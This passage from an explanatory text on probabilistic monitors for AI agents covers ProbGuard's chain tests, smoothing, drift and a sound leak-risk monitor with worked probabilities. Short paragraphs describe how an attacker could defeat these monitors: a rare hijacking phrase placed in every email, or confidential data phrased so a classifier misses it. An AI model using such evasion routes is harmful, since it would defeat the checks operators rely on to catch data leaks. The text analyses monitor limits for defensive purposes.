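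A developer could add the missing fact, as the email assistant's modeller added r, but first has to notice that it is missing. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proposes two tests. The first compares how long successful runs take with what the chain predicts. The second checks whether including the previous state improves the chain's prediction of the next step. On 15 sets of artificial runs in which the previous state mattered, the first test rejected none of the sets, while the second rejected all 15. So a chain can predict the length of runs correctly and still omit history that affects the next step.

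Both tests worked on artificial data, but the paper does not show that real agents' runs pass them. Looking back only one extra state may also miss the influence of something much earlier, such as an email the agent read twenty steps before.

Plain counting gives a probability of zero to any step that never occurred in the recorded runs, so a violation that nobody has seen would look impossible. ProbGuard normally avoids this with Laplace smoothing, which adds one to the count of every step that the developer considers possible. Suppose the agent has left a state 30 times, three next states are possible, and one of them never occurred. Its estimated probability is then (0 + 1) / (30 + 3), or 3 per cent. After 3,000 visits it would be 0.03 per cent. These figures depend only on the number of visits and possible steps. If a step hasn't occurred in 30 visits, its true probability could be anything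 from zero to about 10 per cent. If the developer has wrongly classified a step as impossible, its estimate is zero, however many runs there are.

### When the future differs from the test

Even a correct chain describes only the conditions of its recorded runs. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper, distinguishes two ways those conditions can change. In environmental drift, the agent meets situations that differ from those in the tests. In generative drift, the language model produces kinds of plans that never appeared in the tests.

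A small drift can greatly weaken a bound obtained from a very large test. Suppose three million clean runs bound the risk at one in a million, but one run in a hundred now involves a type of email that the tests did not include. The risk in those runs is unknown, so the overall bound rises to just over one in a hundred. The position paper proposes guarantees that weaken at most in proportion to the drift. Such a limit is hard to establish for text because, as the paper notes, texts with similar wording can have very different meanings.

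An update to the language model can change every probability in the chain, so the developer has to record new runs. ProbGuard also causes some drift itself, because it learns the chain from runs without a monitor and then issues warnings that are meant to change what the agent does. It does not update the chain during operation.

Attackers are a harder problem than drift because they can choose the agent's inputs. Suppose a phrase reliably hijacks the agent but occurs by chance in only one email in ten million. Three million test runs with one email each would have about a 74 per cent chance of missing it. An attacker who finds the phrase can put it in every email, and the measured risk of one in a million is then no guide to the agent's behaviour. ProbGuard would not detect the hijacking directly, since a hijacked robot with an empty microwave is in the same abstract state as one that has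 not been hijacked, but an exact guard on the microwave would still work.

### Probabilities for data instead of behaviour

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that checks each proposed call against the run so far, rather than predicting what the agent will do. It works like an exact monitor but allows for uncertainty about the data, such as whether a file is confidential.

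The probabilities come from classifiers, which estimate how likely a file is to contain sensitive data, and from tests on labelled examples, which measure how often a tool fails. If a tool makes no errors in n tests, the paper's formula for an upper limit on its failure rate gives the familiar 3/n.

In their main example, an agent redacts the file a.txt, combines the result with b.txt and wants to send everything to an outside company. The probability that a.txt is sensitive is 0.9, that b.txt is sensitive 0.2, and that the redaction fails 0.1. Sensitive data leaks if a.txt is sensitive and the redaction fails, or if b.txt is sensitive. If the three events are independent, the risk is:

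```
0.9 × 0.1                  =  0.09
0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2    =  0.272
```

But the events may be related. The redaction tool might fail only on files that are in fact sensitive, which raises the first figure to 0.1. Those failures might also never coincide with a sensitive b.txt, so that the two risks simply add up:

```
0.1 + 0.2  =  0.3
```

If the company blocks messages with a risk of 30 per cent or more, it will let this one through if it assumes independence but block it if it assumes the worst case.

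"Sound" means that the monitor's figure is never below this worst case, however the events are related. Calculating the worst case exactly requires a variable for every combination of facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each added fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use an approximation that considers only single facts and pairs of facts. They prove that it can overestimate the worst case but never underestimates it.

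Soundness does not extend to the probabilities used in the calculation. The monitor treats the measured limits on tool failure rates as certain, although each holds only with a chosen level of confidence. With ten tools and 95 per cent confidence for each, the chance that at least one limit is too low could be as high as 50 per cent. The researchers also assume that attackers cannot influence the failure rates. An attacker who can phrase confidential data so that the classifier misses it would invalidate the bound.

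In tests on recorded runs from two agent benchmarks, the monitor blocked every run whose exact worst-case risk was above the limit. Of the runs it blocked, 98 to 100 per cent were above the limit. A method that assumed independence missed 30 to 40 per cent of the risky runs on one benchmark and 8 to 21 per cent on the other. The proof already guarantees that the monitor catches every risky run, so the low number of unnecessary blocks is the more informative result. The tests used randomly generated probabilities, so they do not show how many real leaks the monitor would prevent.

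Worst-case bounds also become less useful as runs get longer. If an agent combines 50 files, each with a 2 per cent chance of being sensitive, the worst-case probability that at least one is sensitive is 100 per cent, compared with 64 per cent if the files are independent. Solko-Breslin and colleagues note that the bound can approach certainty even when each individual risk is tiny. Their method also needs a description of how each tool passes on sensitive data, which is hard to provide for scripts that an agent writes during the run.

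### Where no exact rule exists

Despite these limits, some decisions have to rest on an estimate. As with planted instructions, no exact rule over words can decide whether a message reveals a company's plans. An exact monitor can either treat every message as confidential, which blocks harmless ones, or treat a classifier's verdict as certain, which discards the classifier's probabilities. In another example from Solko-Breslin and colleagues, a classifier gives two messages probabilities of 45 and 25 per cent of being sensitive. A monitor that blocks only messages above 50 per cent would allow both, but the probability that at least one is sensitive may be as high as 70 per cent.

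Estimates are also useful for accidental mistakes, such as refunding the wrong one of two permitted customers. A sample of 18,445 independent refunds gives the error rate to within one percentage point. If the rate is 2 per cent and a wrong refund costs 40 dollars on average, mistakes cost about 80 cents per refund, which the operator can compare with the cost of a human check. Past refunds are a reasonable guide as long as the model and the customers stay much the same and nobody is trying to cause mistakes.

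An operator can also require both that the exact rules permit a call and that its estimated risk is below the limit. As with Sapien's judge, a wrong estimate then cannot let through a call that the exact rules forbid.
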